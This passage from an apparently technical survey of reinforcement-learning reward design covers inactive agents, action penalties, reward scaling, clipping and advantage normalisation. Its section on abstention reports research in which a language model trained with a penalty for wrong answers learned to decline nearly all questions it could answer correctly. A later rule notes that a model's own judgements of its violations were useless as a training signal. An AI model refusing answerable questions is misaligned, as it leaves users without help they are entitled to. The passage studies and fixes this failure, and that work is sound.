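A curriculum, in which agents first learned to reach their goals and only later to save energy, often helped further. With a more detailed energy formula, the curriculum lowered the average from 75 to 58 when agents had to cross a circle. But it raised the average from 85 to 111 when they had to wait for a moving obstacle, because in the first stage they had learned to rush past it.

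Another experiment isolates the effect of discounting. The agents again learned to reach their goals first and then trained on energy use alone. Those trained with γ = 0.99 soon stopped walking, while those trained without discounting kept walking as efficiently as agents trained with the progress reward. Both groups already knew how to reach the goal, so a lack of skill can't explain why the first group stopped. However, training without discounting from the start is much less stable.

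### Penalties for large actions

Designers of robot controllers often penalise large actions to save energy and reduce wear. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) compares three kinds of policy on simulated robots. A Gaussian policy draws each action from a bell curve. A bang-bang policy always pushes with full force in one direction or the other, and a bang-off-bang policy can also do nothing.

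With frequent rewards, the Gaussian, bang-off-bang and bang-bang policies did about equally well. With rare rewards and a penalty for large actions, the Gaussian and bang-off-bang policies settled at returns of 0, but the bang-bang policy solved the tasks. It incurs the full penalty whatever it does, so exploring less wouldn't reduce its penalty. The bang-off-bang policy could have chosen the same actions, so it failed to learn a solution that was available to it. However, the bang-bang policy can't make small corrections. On a pendulum task with an action penalty, it kept incurring the full penalty even when the pendulum was upright, and the Gaussian policy achieved higher returns.

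### A language model that stops answering

Some developers want language models to say when they don't know an answer. One scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a model is right with probability p, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer when p is above λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 4, this threshold is 80%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with this rule can teach a model to decline everything. Suppose λ is 4, half of the questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right. Answering earns an average reward of 0.75 on easy questions and −3 on hard ones, or −1.125 overall. The optimal policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns 0.375 on average. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions,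 so updates that make it decline hard questions can also make it decline easy ones.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of trivia questions where answering everything loses points on average. They then tested it on 500 questions that it could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, the probability of answering stayed at 1.000.

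Once a model has stopped answering, it recovers very slowly, because the gradient contains the factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5, but only about 0.00002 at a = 0.00002, a level the runs eventually reached. Training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should have helped restore answering, but the gradient of that penalty contains the same factor. In a single run, a larger model with seven billion parameters started answering again after more than 6,000 updates. The problem is not visible in the learning curve, because the average reward rises towards 0 as the model answers fewer questions.

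Che and colleagues prevent the collapse by requiring the model to answer every question during training and report its confidence. They reward it for correct answers and for judging its confidence accurately. After training, the model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below the threshold. The larger model trained this way answered 98% of test questions, with an accuracy of 94%.

### Combining penalties with a reward for the outcome

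Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that agents become inactive because designers misuse penalties, not because penalties are harmful in themselves. They study language-model agents that must follow rules, such as not calling a customer outside business hours, while completing a task. Rewarding only the outcome can't teach such a rule if breaking it doesn't make the task fail.

The method keeps the outcome reward and adds a second signal. A program checks every action, subtracts a penalty if the action breaks a rule and adds a credit if the agent does something a rule requires. The algorithm normalises the two signals separately so that neither dominates the other. Training starts with a few scripted examples of correct behaviour, and the second signal fades out once the agent follows the rules reliably.

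On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell to nearly zero and task success stayed high. On TerminalBench, which uses real shell commands, the method reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to 13 per episode, so the agents did not become passive. But they completed only about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% for outcome-only training, so this experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would slow down a more capable agent.

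Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. When the only signal was a penalty for failed steps, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for progress prevented this in one run out of three. With three other signals, which used credits without penalties, the agent kept succeeding in every run. None of the five signals combined the penalty with only an outcome reward, so the evidence for that combination comes from the other tasks.

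A penalty can dominate early training even when there is an outcome reward. When every attempt at a task fails, the outcome rewards cancel out, as with the programming puzzles described earlier, and the attempts' scores differ only by their penalties. Suppose three failed attempts break one, two and three rules, and a fourth does nothing. The fourth has the best score, so the update makes doing nothing more likely.

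Li and Shi suggest four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that the rule requires.
4. Make sure the agent can find the right behaviour early in training, with demonstrations if necessary, and choose a target it can't game. In one test, a model's judgements of its own violations were useless as a training signal, although a program that checked the same rules worked.

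The advice against penalising a lack of progress is too strict for tasks like MountainCar, where standing still doesn't avoid the penalty. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes another penalty that an agent can't avoid by waiting. It penalises the agent whenever an action produces an observation that the agent has already seen in the same episode. If every action tried too early returns the same error message, the agent is penalised for each such error after the first, whichever action caused it. This teaches the agent to check what an action requires before trying it. If failed actions leave everything else unchanged, the agent loses no information by avoiding them.

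An outcome reward doesn't always prevent inaction. The simulated pedestrians were rewarded for reaching the goal and the trivia model for correct answers, but both stopped acting. Li and Shi found a similar failure on an airline customer-service benchmark. With generic rules, such as confirming before making a change, the agent became inactive within a few updates, while outcome-only training worked. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone.

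The outcome reward has to exceed the penalties, and the agent has to earn it often enough to learn from it. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties for tool use from early in training may lead a language model to avoid tools, such as a search engine, altogether.

### An agent that never stops

Penalties can also contribute to the opposite problem, in which an agent keeps acting when it should stop. In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization*, Singh and Singh (2026) trained an agent to adjust a box around an object in a photograph, with up to 15 steps and the option to stop at any of them. An early version of the reward gave credit for the overlap between box and object at every step, added a bonus for stopping, and penalised any departure from the box's previous motion. By the 26th training epoch, the probability of stopping had fallen below 1%,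 and it never recovered. The agent kept shifting the box until it ran out of steps. Detection accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.490 for the original boxes to 0.035 after the agent adjusted them.

The motion penalty is only part of the explanation. Early in training, the agent earned about 0.42 per step for overlap, or 6.3 over 15 steps, while the bonus for stopping was typically at most 6, so the agent had a reason to keep going. The penalty made this worse by favouring boxes that moved at a constant speed, even though an agent has to slow down as it nears its target.

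Singh and Singh replaced the motion penalty with one for abrupt changes in the agent's actions, and the probability of stopping rose to 69%. But the reward that worked was also based on improvements in overlap instead of the overlap itself, which removed the incentive to continue. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the harm done by the motion penalty and is weak evidence against Li and Shi's view.

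### When not trading is correct

Trading costs can make inactivity the right choice. Take the one-asset example from the previous section, with μ = 0.0005 and σ = 0.01 a day. With a variance penalty of weight λ = 5 and no trading costs, the best position is 50% of the account. Now suppose that trading costs a fraction k = 0.001 of the amount traded. If the agent moves once from position w₀ to w and then holds it, its objective is

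$$\frac{\mu w - \lambda\sigma^2 w^2}{1-\gamma} - k\,|w - w_0|$$

A small purchase is worthwhile only if it raises the first term by more than it costs, and the same goes for a small sale. The agent should therefore not trade if its position is already within this distance of 50%:

$$\frac{k\,(1-\gamma)}{2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

At γ = 0.9, the distance is 10 percentage points, so an agent that already holds between 40% and 60% should do nothing. An agent in cash should buy until it reaches 40%. At γ = 0.5, the range extends from 0% to 100%, so never buying is optimal for an agent in cash, although the same policy would be a failure at γ = 0.9.

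Similarly, an agent that trades on short-term forecasts should ignore a predicted rise of 0.15%, because buying and then selling costs about 0.2%.

The range exists because the cost is proportional to the size of the trade. Seyde and colleagues describe the same effect in robots, where a penalty proportional to force makes it optimal to apply no force whenever pushing would bring too little benefit. If the cost or penalty grows with the square of the action instead, it is almost zero for very small actions, and the range disappears.

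### Checks before training

A designer can find many of these problems before training by scoring three simple policies under the reward, using the agent's discount factor. One does nothing, one acts at random, and one is a rough but competent policy written by hand. In the effort-and-goal example, suppose the random policy walks for 300 steps without finding the goal, and the competent one reaches it in 120 steps instead of 100.

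| Reward and discount factor | Inactive | Random | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward 15, γ = 1 | 0 | −30 | 3 |
| Goal reward 15, γ = 0.99 | 0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Goal reward 30, γ = 0.99 | 0 | −9.5 | 2.0 |
| Goal reward 15, γ = 0.99, standing still also costs 0.1 a step | −9.5 | −9.5 | −2.5 |

If the competent policy scores below the inactive one, the designer should first try to improve the competent policy, since a better version may outscore inactivity. With a goal reward of 15 and γ = 0.99, even a perfect walk returns −0.85, so the designer has to change the reward or the discount factor.

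An untrained agent may learn to do nothing even when the competent policy outscores the inactive one, if the random policy scores far below both, as it does with a goal reward of 30. Starting some episodes near the goal, providing demonstrations or introducing the penalty later can help. Penalizing time instead of effort gives the inactive and random policies the same score, so an untrained agent gains nothing by standing still.

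For a small problem, the designer can calculate the optimal policy exactly with *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In a teaching example from *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a student set the reward for falling into a pit to +5, and the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs. Value iteration showed that even with this reward, the optimal policy was to go to the goal, for a return of 6.38 compared with about 4.0 for the pit. The agent rarely got far enough to learn about the goal because the pit was closer and ended the episode.

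The three simple policies should also be scored with the evaluation measure. Energy use alone would have favoured the stationary pedestrians, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues later added a penalty for any pedestrian that did not reach its destination.

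## Setting the scale of the rewards

After choosing the terms of a reward and their weights, the designer has to choose the reward's overall scale. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the optimal policy, but it can change the policy that the learning algorithm converges to. This is because some numbers in the algorithm, such as its step size and the initial weights of its network, do not scale with the rewards.

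Multiplying every reward by the same positive number can change what an agent learns if it uses a policy gradient method or a neural network. It doesn't change the ranking of actions for a Q-learner that keeps its estimates in a table and starts them all at 0, because the estimates are multiplied by the same number.

### Updates that are too large or too small

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Its policy has a single parameter x, and the odds of choosing the better action are eˣ to 1. At first x is 0, so the agent chooses each action with a probability of 50%. It learns by policy gradient without a baseline, with a step size of 0.1. If it tries the worse action first, the update makes that action more likely, because its reward is positive. The parameter falls by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of the better action drops to 48.8%. Later updates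 correct this, and on average that probability takes about 44 updates to rise from 50% to 73%.

With rewards 100 times as large, the same first update lowers x by 5 and reduces the probability of the better action to 0.7%. Each further try of the worse action lowers x again, so the agent typically makes about 15,000 more choices before it tries the better one. With rewards a thousandth of the original size, raising the better action's probability from 50% to 73% takes about 44,000 updates. In this example, the designer could undo the change of scale by dividing the step size by the same factor.

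The critic has its own limits. Take a tiny network that predicts the value of a single state as the product of two weights, a × b. If the true value is v, gradient descent on half the squared error can settle at the right answer only if

$$\alpha\,(a^2+b^2) < 2$$

where α is the step size. Since a² + b² is at least 2ab, which equals 2v at the right answer, v must be below 1/α. With a step size of 0.01, the critic can learn the value of a state worth 1 at a reward scale of 50, but at a scale of 500 its updates keep overshooting. Very small rewards cause a different problem. According to Schaul and colleagues, an untrained value network typically produces random outputs of around 0.01. At a scale of 0.001, a reward of 1 is only a tenth of that noise.

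### Gradient limits and optimisers

Many implementations shorten any gradient that exceeds a set length. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a limit of 5 on Atari games. With that limit, gradients of length 1 and 4 are unchanged. If larger rewards stretch them to 100 and 400, the algorithm shortens both to 5, and a surprising batch of data no longer has a larger effect on learning than a routine one.

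Optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but it also limits each weight to moving by roughly the step size per update, however large the error is. With a step size of 0.001, a weight takes about a million updates to grow by 1,000.

Schaul and colleagues saw a similar delay in the Atari game Skiing, where every step brings a large negative reward. Their agent took up to 500 million frames to predict the average return correctly. When they started the critic's output at the average return instead of near 0, the agent learned faster and passed human-level play within 2 billion frames.

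### Saturated and dead units

A large update can also disable parts of a network. Some networks use the tanh function, whose slope falls from 1 at an input of 0 to only 0.0002 at an input of 5. If an early update pushes a unit's input that far from 0, later updates hardly change the unit. Another common unit, the ReLU, outputs 0 for any negative input. If an update makes its input negative in every state, its gradient is 0 everywhere and it may never recover.

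### The balance between policy and critic

Many agents use one network for both the policy and the critic and train it on the sum of a policy loss and a critic loss. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies the policy loss by 10 but the critic's squared error by 100, so the critic loss dominates the updates to the shared layers. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1 makes the policy loss dominate instead, and the critic may stay inaccurate. Dividing the weight of the critic loss by the reward scale returns the two losses to their original ratio.

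Schaul and colleagues measured how much a similar imbalance hurt performance. They trained a network to predict ten returns at once, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. The losses typically differed by a factor of 100 between discount factors, and by even more between clipped and unclipped rewards. Without rescaling, the ten-output agent played 57 Atari games about as well as an agent with a single output. It did much better once the losses were balanced, though the researchers ran each game only once.

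### When scale changes the objective

Some algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always picks the same action and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a coin toss. The weight of the bonus is called the *temperature*, τ. Because the bonus doesn't grow with the rewards, their scale now affects which policy is best.

Suppose one action earns 1 more than the other, and the designer multiplies all rewards by k. If the agent picks the better action with probability p, it maximises kp + τH(p), where H is the entropy. The slope in p is

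$$k - \tau \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is zero at p = 1/(1 + e^(−k/τ)). At a temperature of 1, this gives the following optimal policies.

| Reward scale | Probability of the better action | Average reward given up per choice, in original units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.475 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

At a reward scale of 0.1, an agent that behaves almost at random has learned correctly, so further training won't help. In longer tasks, a small scale can also make the agent avoid finishing. If scaling reduces the reward for reaching a goal from 10 to 0.1, an agent with two actions can earn more by behaving randomly for one extra step, because that brings a bonus of up to 0.69.

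*Soft actor-critic* is a widely used method built around this bonus. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested several reward scales on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform and performed badly. With large ones, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became nearly deterministic, and it explored too little to escape poor local optima. The researchers found that reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task. They chose 5 for four of their six simulated robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

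In a second paper that year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, made the temperature adjust itself. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the algorithm changes the temperature after each update:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau - \eta\,(\text{current entropy} - \text{target entropy})$$

Here η is a small step size. The temperature rises when the policy is too predictable and falls when it is too random. In the two-action example, a target of 0.58 gives a probability of 73% at any scale, because the temperature settles at 0.1, 1 or 10 to match the rewards. The target applies to the average over states, so the policy can still strongly favor an action in states where it is clearly better.

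Automatic adjustment worked well on all the simulated robots in the paper, without separate tuning for each. It also helps within a single training run, because rewards tend to grow as the policy improves. But it only corrects the balance between reward and entropy, so a badly scaled reward can still cause problems in training the critic.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers who train language models often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. They commonly measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the better one earns k more reward. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer by e^(k/β). If the reference model gives that answer 1% of the time and β is 1, the best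 policy gives it 1.1% of the time when k is 0.1, 2.7% when k is 1 and 99.6% when k is 10. A designer who rescales the rewards has to multiply β by the same factor to keep the same best policy.

A penalty for moving away from the previous policy has a different effect, because the comparison point moves with every update. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) analyses a version of PPO with this penalty. In its idealised form, scale affects only the speed of learning, because every update multiplies the odds of the better action by e^(k/β). An agent that starts with a 1% chance of choosing the better action reaches 99.6% after ten updates at a scale of 1 and after a hundred at a scale of 0.1.

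### Reward clipping

Atari games vary widely in how many points they award. The deep Q-network's training procedure clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings could be used for every game, and many later agents did the same. Clipping keeps updates similar in size across games, but it discards the relative sizes of rewards, which scaling preserves.

| Option | Actual points | Points divided by 100 | Clipped reward |
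|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coins worth 1 each | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| One chest worth 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine gains of 1 and one loss of 50 | −41 | −0.41 | 8 |

If all the options take equally long, an agent with clipped rewards collects coins and ignores the chest. It also prefers the third option to the chest, even though the third option loses points. Hessel and colleagues note that if every non-zero reward is larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it scores.

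Clipping rewards works surprisingly well on Atari. Hessel and colleagues compared it with raw rewards and with *PopArt*, which rescales the critic's targets using their running mean and standard deviation. All the agents used A2C, an actor–critic method. Raw rewards gave very poor results, even with RMSProp and a limit on gradients. Clipping had the highest median score across 57 games, clearly ahead of PopArt. On several games, including Centipede, PopArt did much better because the agent with clipped rewards got stuck on a suboptimal policy.

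The advantage of clipping probably doesn't come only from better-sized updates, since PopArt provides those too. In many Atari games, agents can do well by scoring often, and frequent small rewards are easier to learn from than rare large ones. But Schaul and colleagues describe Skiing and Bowling as impossible to solve with clipped rewards. In trading, clipping would hide the difference between a small loss and a ruinous one.

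### Early measurements of the effect of scale

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested reward scales with DDPG, an actor–critic method for continuous actions. Agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, failed to learn at scales below 0.01. Other robots and scales showed no consistent pattern. The effect of scale also changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. This suggests that the cause lay in the network, and they mention saturated units as one possibility. Papers at the time often recommended a scale of 0.1 for DDPG, but these results give little reason to expect one scale to suit every task.

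Hessel and colleagues tested A2C on a chain of nine states, with the policy and values stored in tables. Performance fell quickly when the reward scale was much smaller or larger than 1, while A2C with PopArt did better across several orders of magnitude. Adjusting the step size for each scale would also have worked on this small problem.

For PPO, Hsu and colleagues found that scaling the rewards more than doubled the average score on three simulated robots, Humanoid, Walker and Hopper. Earlier implementations had divided rewards by the standard deviation of accumulated returns, but scaling by a constant did just as well. The researchers suggest that scaling brings the rewards, which had dominated the estimated advantages, closer in size to the critic's initial outputs. They did not test whether a better starting point for the critic would have the same benefit.

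### The Catch experiments

In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (September 2026), Luo measured how well several methods perform at reward scales from 0.001 to 1,000 in Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play. At a scale of 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 on its own and 0.996 with PopArt. At low scales, both versions scored close to 0. Plain A2C scored 0.996 in a separate test that did not vary the scale, so it can learn the game.

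PopArt helped only with large rewards, perhaps because it adapts to them faster than to small ones. Hessel and colleagues updated its running averages with a step size of 0.0003. Suppose the running average of the squared return starts at 1. If the true average is a million, the first update raises the running average to about 300. If the true average is a millionth, the running average takes about 46,000 updates to fall that far. An entropy bonus that isn't scaled down with the rewards would also hurt both versions.

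Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule that researchers found by automated search. It scored at least 0.8 on Catch at every reward scale from 0.001 to 1,000. The rule carries an internal memory from one update to the next. When Luo reset this memory to zero after every update, the usable range shrank to scales between 1 and 1,000. In a version of Catch with longer episodes, the full rule worked over only a thousandfold range of scales, and the rule without memory worked over a hundredfold range.

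Disco103 also compresses large values and predicts them with a classification-style critic. Luo removed the compression in one test and narrowed the range of values in another, and the memory still made a large difference at low scales. Disco103's tolerance of small rewards therefore seems to come mainly from the memory. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, however, the rule worked at all five tested scales even without the memory.

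### Scaling that helps early but not late

In two 2025 studies, an agent controls a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits, a problem known as OneMax. In each round, the agent sets how many candidate strings the algorithm creates. Its reward is the gain in correct bits minus the number of candidates tested. When n is larger, the agent can choose to create more candidates, so the rewards vary more.

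Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. On 100-bit problems, it found good policies early in training but then lost them, and from then on it chose the smallest number of candidates in most states.

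*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, compared the original reward with the same reward divided by n. Because n is constant for any one problem size, dividing by it doesn't change the optimal policy. The researchers tested the learned policy every 2,000 steps and counted how often it roughly matched a policy derived from theory. With 100 bits, dividing by n raised this share from 5% to 29%, but the share was only 18% in the second half of training and 9% in the last quarter. With 200 and 300 bits, it was 0 in every period.

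Scaling the reward reduced the average number of tests needed by DDQN's best policy for 100 bits from 644 to 584, below the 593 needed by the policy from theory. PPO improved less, from 667 to 640. The choice of scale mattered even though the DDQN agents used Adam, which automatically rescales its updates.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the later decline mainly to too little exploration, but raising the share of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% did not solve the problem. Adding a suitable constant to every reward helped DDQN, as did training without discounting. However, a constant can also change the best policy here because episodes vary in length. Designers who use this remedy should therefore still judge the agent by the number of tests.

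### Comparing the remedies

Scaling rewards by a fixed constant is the simplest remedy, and Hsu and colleagues' results suggest it is often enough. However, the designer has to find a suitable value, and the constant stays the same even when returns grow a hundredfold during training.

*Return-based scaling*, the method that Schaul and colleagues proposed, divides the critic's errors by an estimate of their typical size early in training:

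$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

R is the reward for a step and G is the return. The discount factor γ has a variance because it counts as 0 on the last step of an episode. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps, γ is 0.99 on all but the last step, and the only reward is 1 at the end. Then Var(R) is 0.0099, Var(γ) is 0.0097 and the average of G² is 0.435, so σ is about 0.12. Dividing by σ turns an error of 1 into 8.4. If the reward were 1,000, σ would be about 119, and an error of 1,000 would also become 8.4.

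PopArt rescales what the critic learns to predict. The critic outputs a normalised value n(s), and the algorithm converts it back to ordinary units as v(s) = μ + σn(s), where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of returns. Changing μ and σ would normally alter every prediction at once. To prevent this, PopArt corrects the weights w and bias b of the last layer:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

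For example, if μ = 0, σ = 10, w = 2 and b = 1, the prediction for an input x is 10(2x + 1) = 20x + 10. If μ rises to 5 and σ to 20, the new weight is 1 and the new bias is 0.25. The prediction is then 5 + 20(x + 0.25), which is still 20x + 10.

PopArt sets the scale from recent returns, while return-based scaling uses all the data the agent has ever seen. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets at a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale jumped after these resets and performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable. With a single output, return-based scaling brought no meaningful gain over an unscaled agent, whose optimiser, Adam, already handled most differences in scale. These comparisons come from the researchers who proposed return-based scaling.

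A *compressing transform* shrinks large values more than small ones. Disco103 uses

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + 0.001\,x$$

which turns 1 into 0.42, 100 into 9.15 and 10,000 into 109. The critic learns f of the return, and the algorithm converts its predictions back. This is accurate if the return is certain. If an action returns 100 or 0 with equal probability, however, the average of f is 4.57, which converts back to about 30 instead of the correct 50. The agent would then prefer a certain return of 40. Like a logarithmic reward, the transform makes the agent more cautious than its designer may have intended.

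A *classification-style critic* spreads probability over a fixed set of possible values instead of predicting one number. Disco103 uses 601 values, from −300 to 300 on the compressed scale. For a target of 4.3, the critic learns to put 70% on 4 and 30% on 5. The gradient for each value's output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, multiplied by a fixed weight, so a huge return can't cause a huge gradient.

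Because its range is fixed, such a critic cannot distinguish between returns above about 58,700 with the transform, or above 300 without it. Small returns also remain hard to learn, because a return of 0.001 shifts the target probabilities by only 0.05 percentage points.

| Remedy | Does it preserve the objective? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed constant | Yes, if other terms such as an entropy bonus scale with it | Doesn't adapt during training |
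| Return-based scaling | Yes | Reacts slowly if returns change |
| PopArt | Yes | Can overreact to rare, extreme rewards |
| Compressing transform | Not if returns are random | Undervalues risky actions |
| Classification-style critic | Yes, within its range | Can't tell apart returns outside the range |
| Reward clipping | Not in general | Ignores the size of large gains and losses |

### Running a scale sweep

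1. Record the returns of a random policy and of a rough, competent one. Start with a constant that brings typical returns to somewhere between 1 and 10.
2. Try scales of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times that constant, with at least five training runs each.
3. Multiply the entropy temperature and the weight of any reference-model penalty by the same factor, and divide the weight of a variance penalty by it. The optimal policy then stays the same across the sweep, and any clear difference in results means that some runs have not reached it.
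4. Repeat the best and worst scales with a smaller and a larger step size. If a different step size rescues the worst scale, the size of the updates was the main problem.
5. Compare the agents by the evaluation measure or by returns in the original units. Test them throughout training and save the policies, because a good one may not last.
6. Choose a scale from the middle of the range that works, since returns may grow or shrink later.

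The following signs help to show in which direction to move.

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The policy stays almost uniform | Rewards are too small for the temperature or the step size |
| The policy becomes almost deterministic before returns improve | Rewards are too large |
| The algorithm shortens nearly every gradient | Rewards are too large for the limit |
| The critic's predictions stay far smaller than the actual returns | Rewards are too large for the critic to reach with its step size |
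| Many units always output 0 or sit at their limits | An earlier update was too large |
| The critic's gradient dwarfs the policy's in a shared network | The critic loss needs a lower weight, or the rewards a smaller scale |
| Results are good early and then decline at every scale | The cause is probably something else, such as exploration or the discount factor |

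## Normalising rewards and advantages during training

When an algorithm normalises rewards or advantages, it computes the scale from data that the current policy has produced, so the scale changes as the agent learns, unlike a fixed reward scale. Most methods also subtract a mean. PopArt subtracts it from the critic's targets, but many algorithms subtract it from the rewards, returns or advantages used to update the policy.

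Whether dividing rewards or advantages changes the best policy depends largely on how much of the data shares a divisor. If all the data in a stretch of training shares the same divisor, only the size of the updates changes. If each prompt has its own divisor, an improvement on one prompt can count for more than the same improvement on another.

### Running normalisation of rewards and returns

The simplest method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns and replaces each return G with

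$$\hat G = \frac{G-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The designer doesn't have to guess the typical return in advance, and updates stay similar in size if returns grow from 1 to 100 as the agent improves.

Standardising also makes policy gradients indifferent to the scale and offset of the returns. Suppose the designer replaces every return G with kG + c, where k is positive. The mean becomes kμ + c and the standard deviation becomes kσ. Leaving out ε, the standardised return is

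$$\frac{(kG+c)-(k\mu+c)}{k\sigma} = \frac{G-\mu}{\sigma}$$

which is the same as before, so the updates are the same too.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. They trained groups of agents in games where each agent gains by being selfish but all do better by cooperating, and rescaled the rewards during training. The rescaling did not affect ordinary policy gradient learning with standardised returns. It greatly reduced cooperation in most of the tests of a method in which agents rewarded each other with fixed-value tokens, because the tokens became too small or too large relative to the other rewards.

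The argument about offsets applies only when every return shifts by the same c. Adding a constant to every reward does this only if all episodes have the same length, as they did in these games. Standardising therefore doesn't fix the problem caused by the maze's step penalty. In a batch with equally many walks to the goal and falls into the pit, the walks get a standardised return of −1 and the falls get +1, so the agent still learns to fall into the pit.

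Subtracting a running mean from individual rewards, instead of from returns, can remove the incentive that the rewards were meant to create. For example, an agent that balances a pole earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. Subtracting the mean leaves 0 for every step, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep the pole up. A safer method is to divide the rewards by the standard deviation of the returns without subtracting a mean.

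Running statistics also lag behind the policy. If returns average 0 for 1,000 episodes and then rise to 100, a plain average of all episodes is only about 9 after 100 more episodes. Until it catches up, an episode that is poor by the new standard looks far better than average. An average that gives less weight to old data adjusts faster but is noisier.

*K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) replaces the running mean with a Kalman filter, which gives each new return more weight when the current estimate is uncertain. Xia and Li report faster and steadier learning on pole balancing and LunarLander. But in the simpler of their two versions, the divisor depends only on preset noise levels, so it soon settles at a constant and no longer adapts to the scale of the returns.

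### Batch normalisation of advantages

Many implementations of PPO standardise the advantages in each batch before updating the policy:

$$\tilde A = \frac{A-\bar A}{\sigma_A}$$

Here Ā and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the batch. Since the whole batch shares one divisor, no state or prompt in it gains weight relative to another. But normalisation keeps updates at full size even when the policy is nearly as good as it can be and the updates should be shrinking. Early in training, advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 become +1 and −1. Later, the remaining advantages may be +0.01 and −0.01 and consist mostly of the critic's errors, but they also become +1 and −1.

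Subtracting the mean can also reverse the sign of an advantage. If the batch's mean advantage is 0.3, an action with an advantage of 0.1 ends up at -0.2. The update then makes that action less likely, even though it was better than the policy's average from that state.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, compared training with and without batch normalisation on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used only 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve, so a sound method should reach a success rate of nearly 100%. Both versions earned similar rewards. With normalisation, however, the largest advantages kept growing as the model approached a perfect success rate, and overfitting reduced its accuracy on a separate mathematics competition more than it did without normalisation.

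On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, leaving out the normalisation brought only a modest gain. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model was not yet close enough to its best performance for the problem to matter much. They still recommend unnormalised advantages as the default.

### Normalisation within a group of answers

Developers of reasoning models often do without a critic. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt G times, and the other answers show how well it usually does. If answer i has reward R_i, its advantage is

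$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ, along with a separate adjustment for the length of the answers.

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the G answers are right, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

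In a group of eight answers with seven right, the mean reward is 0.875 and σ is 0.331. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.875/0.331 = −2.65, and each right answer gets 0.125/0.331 = +0.38.

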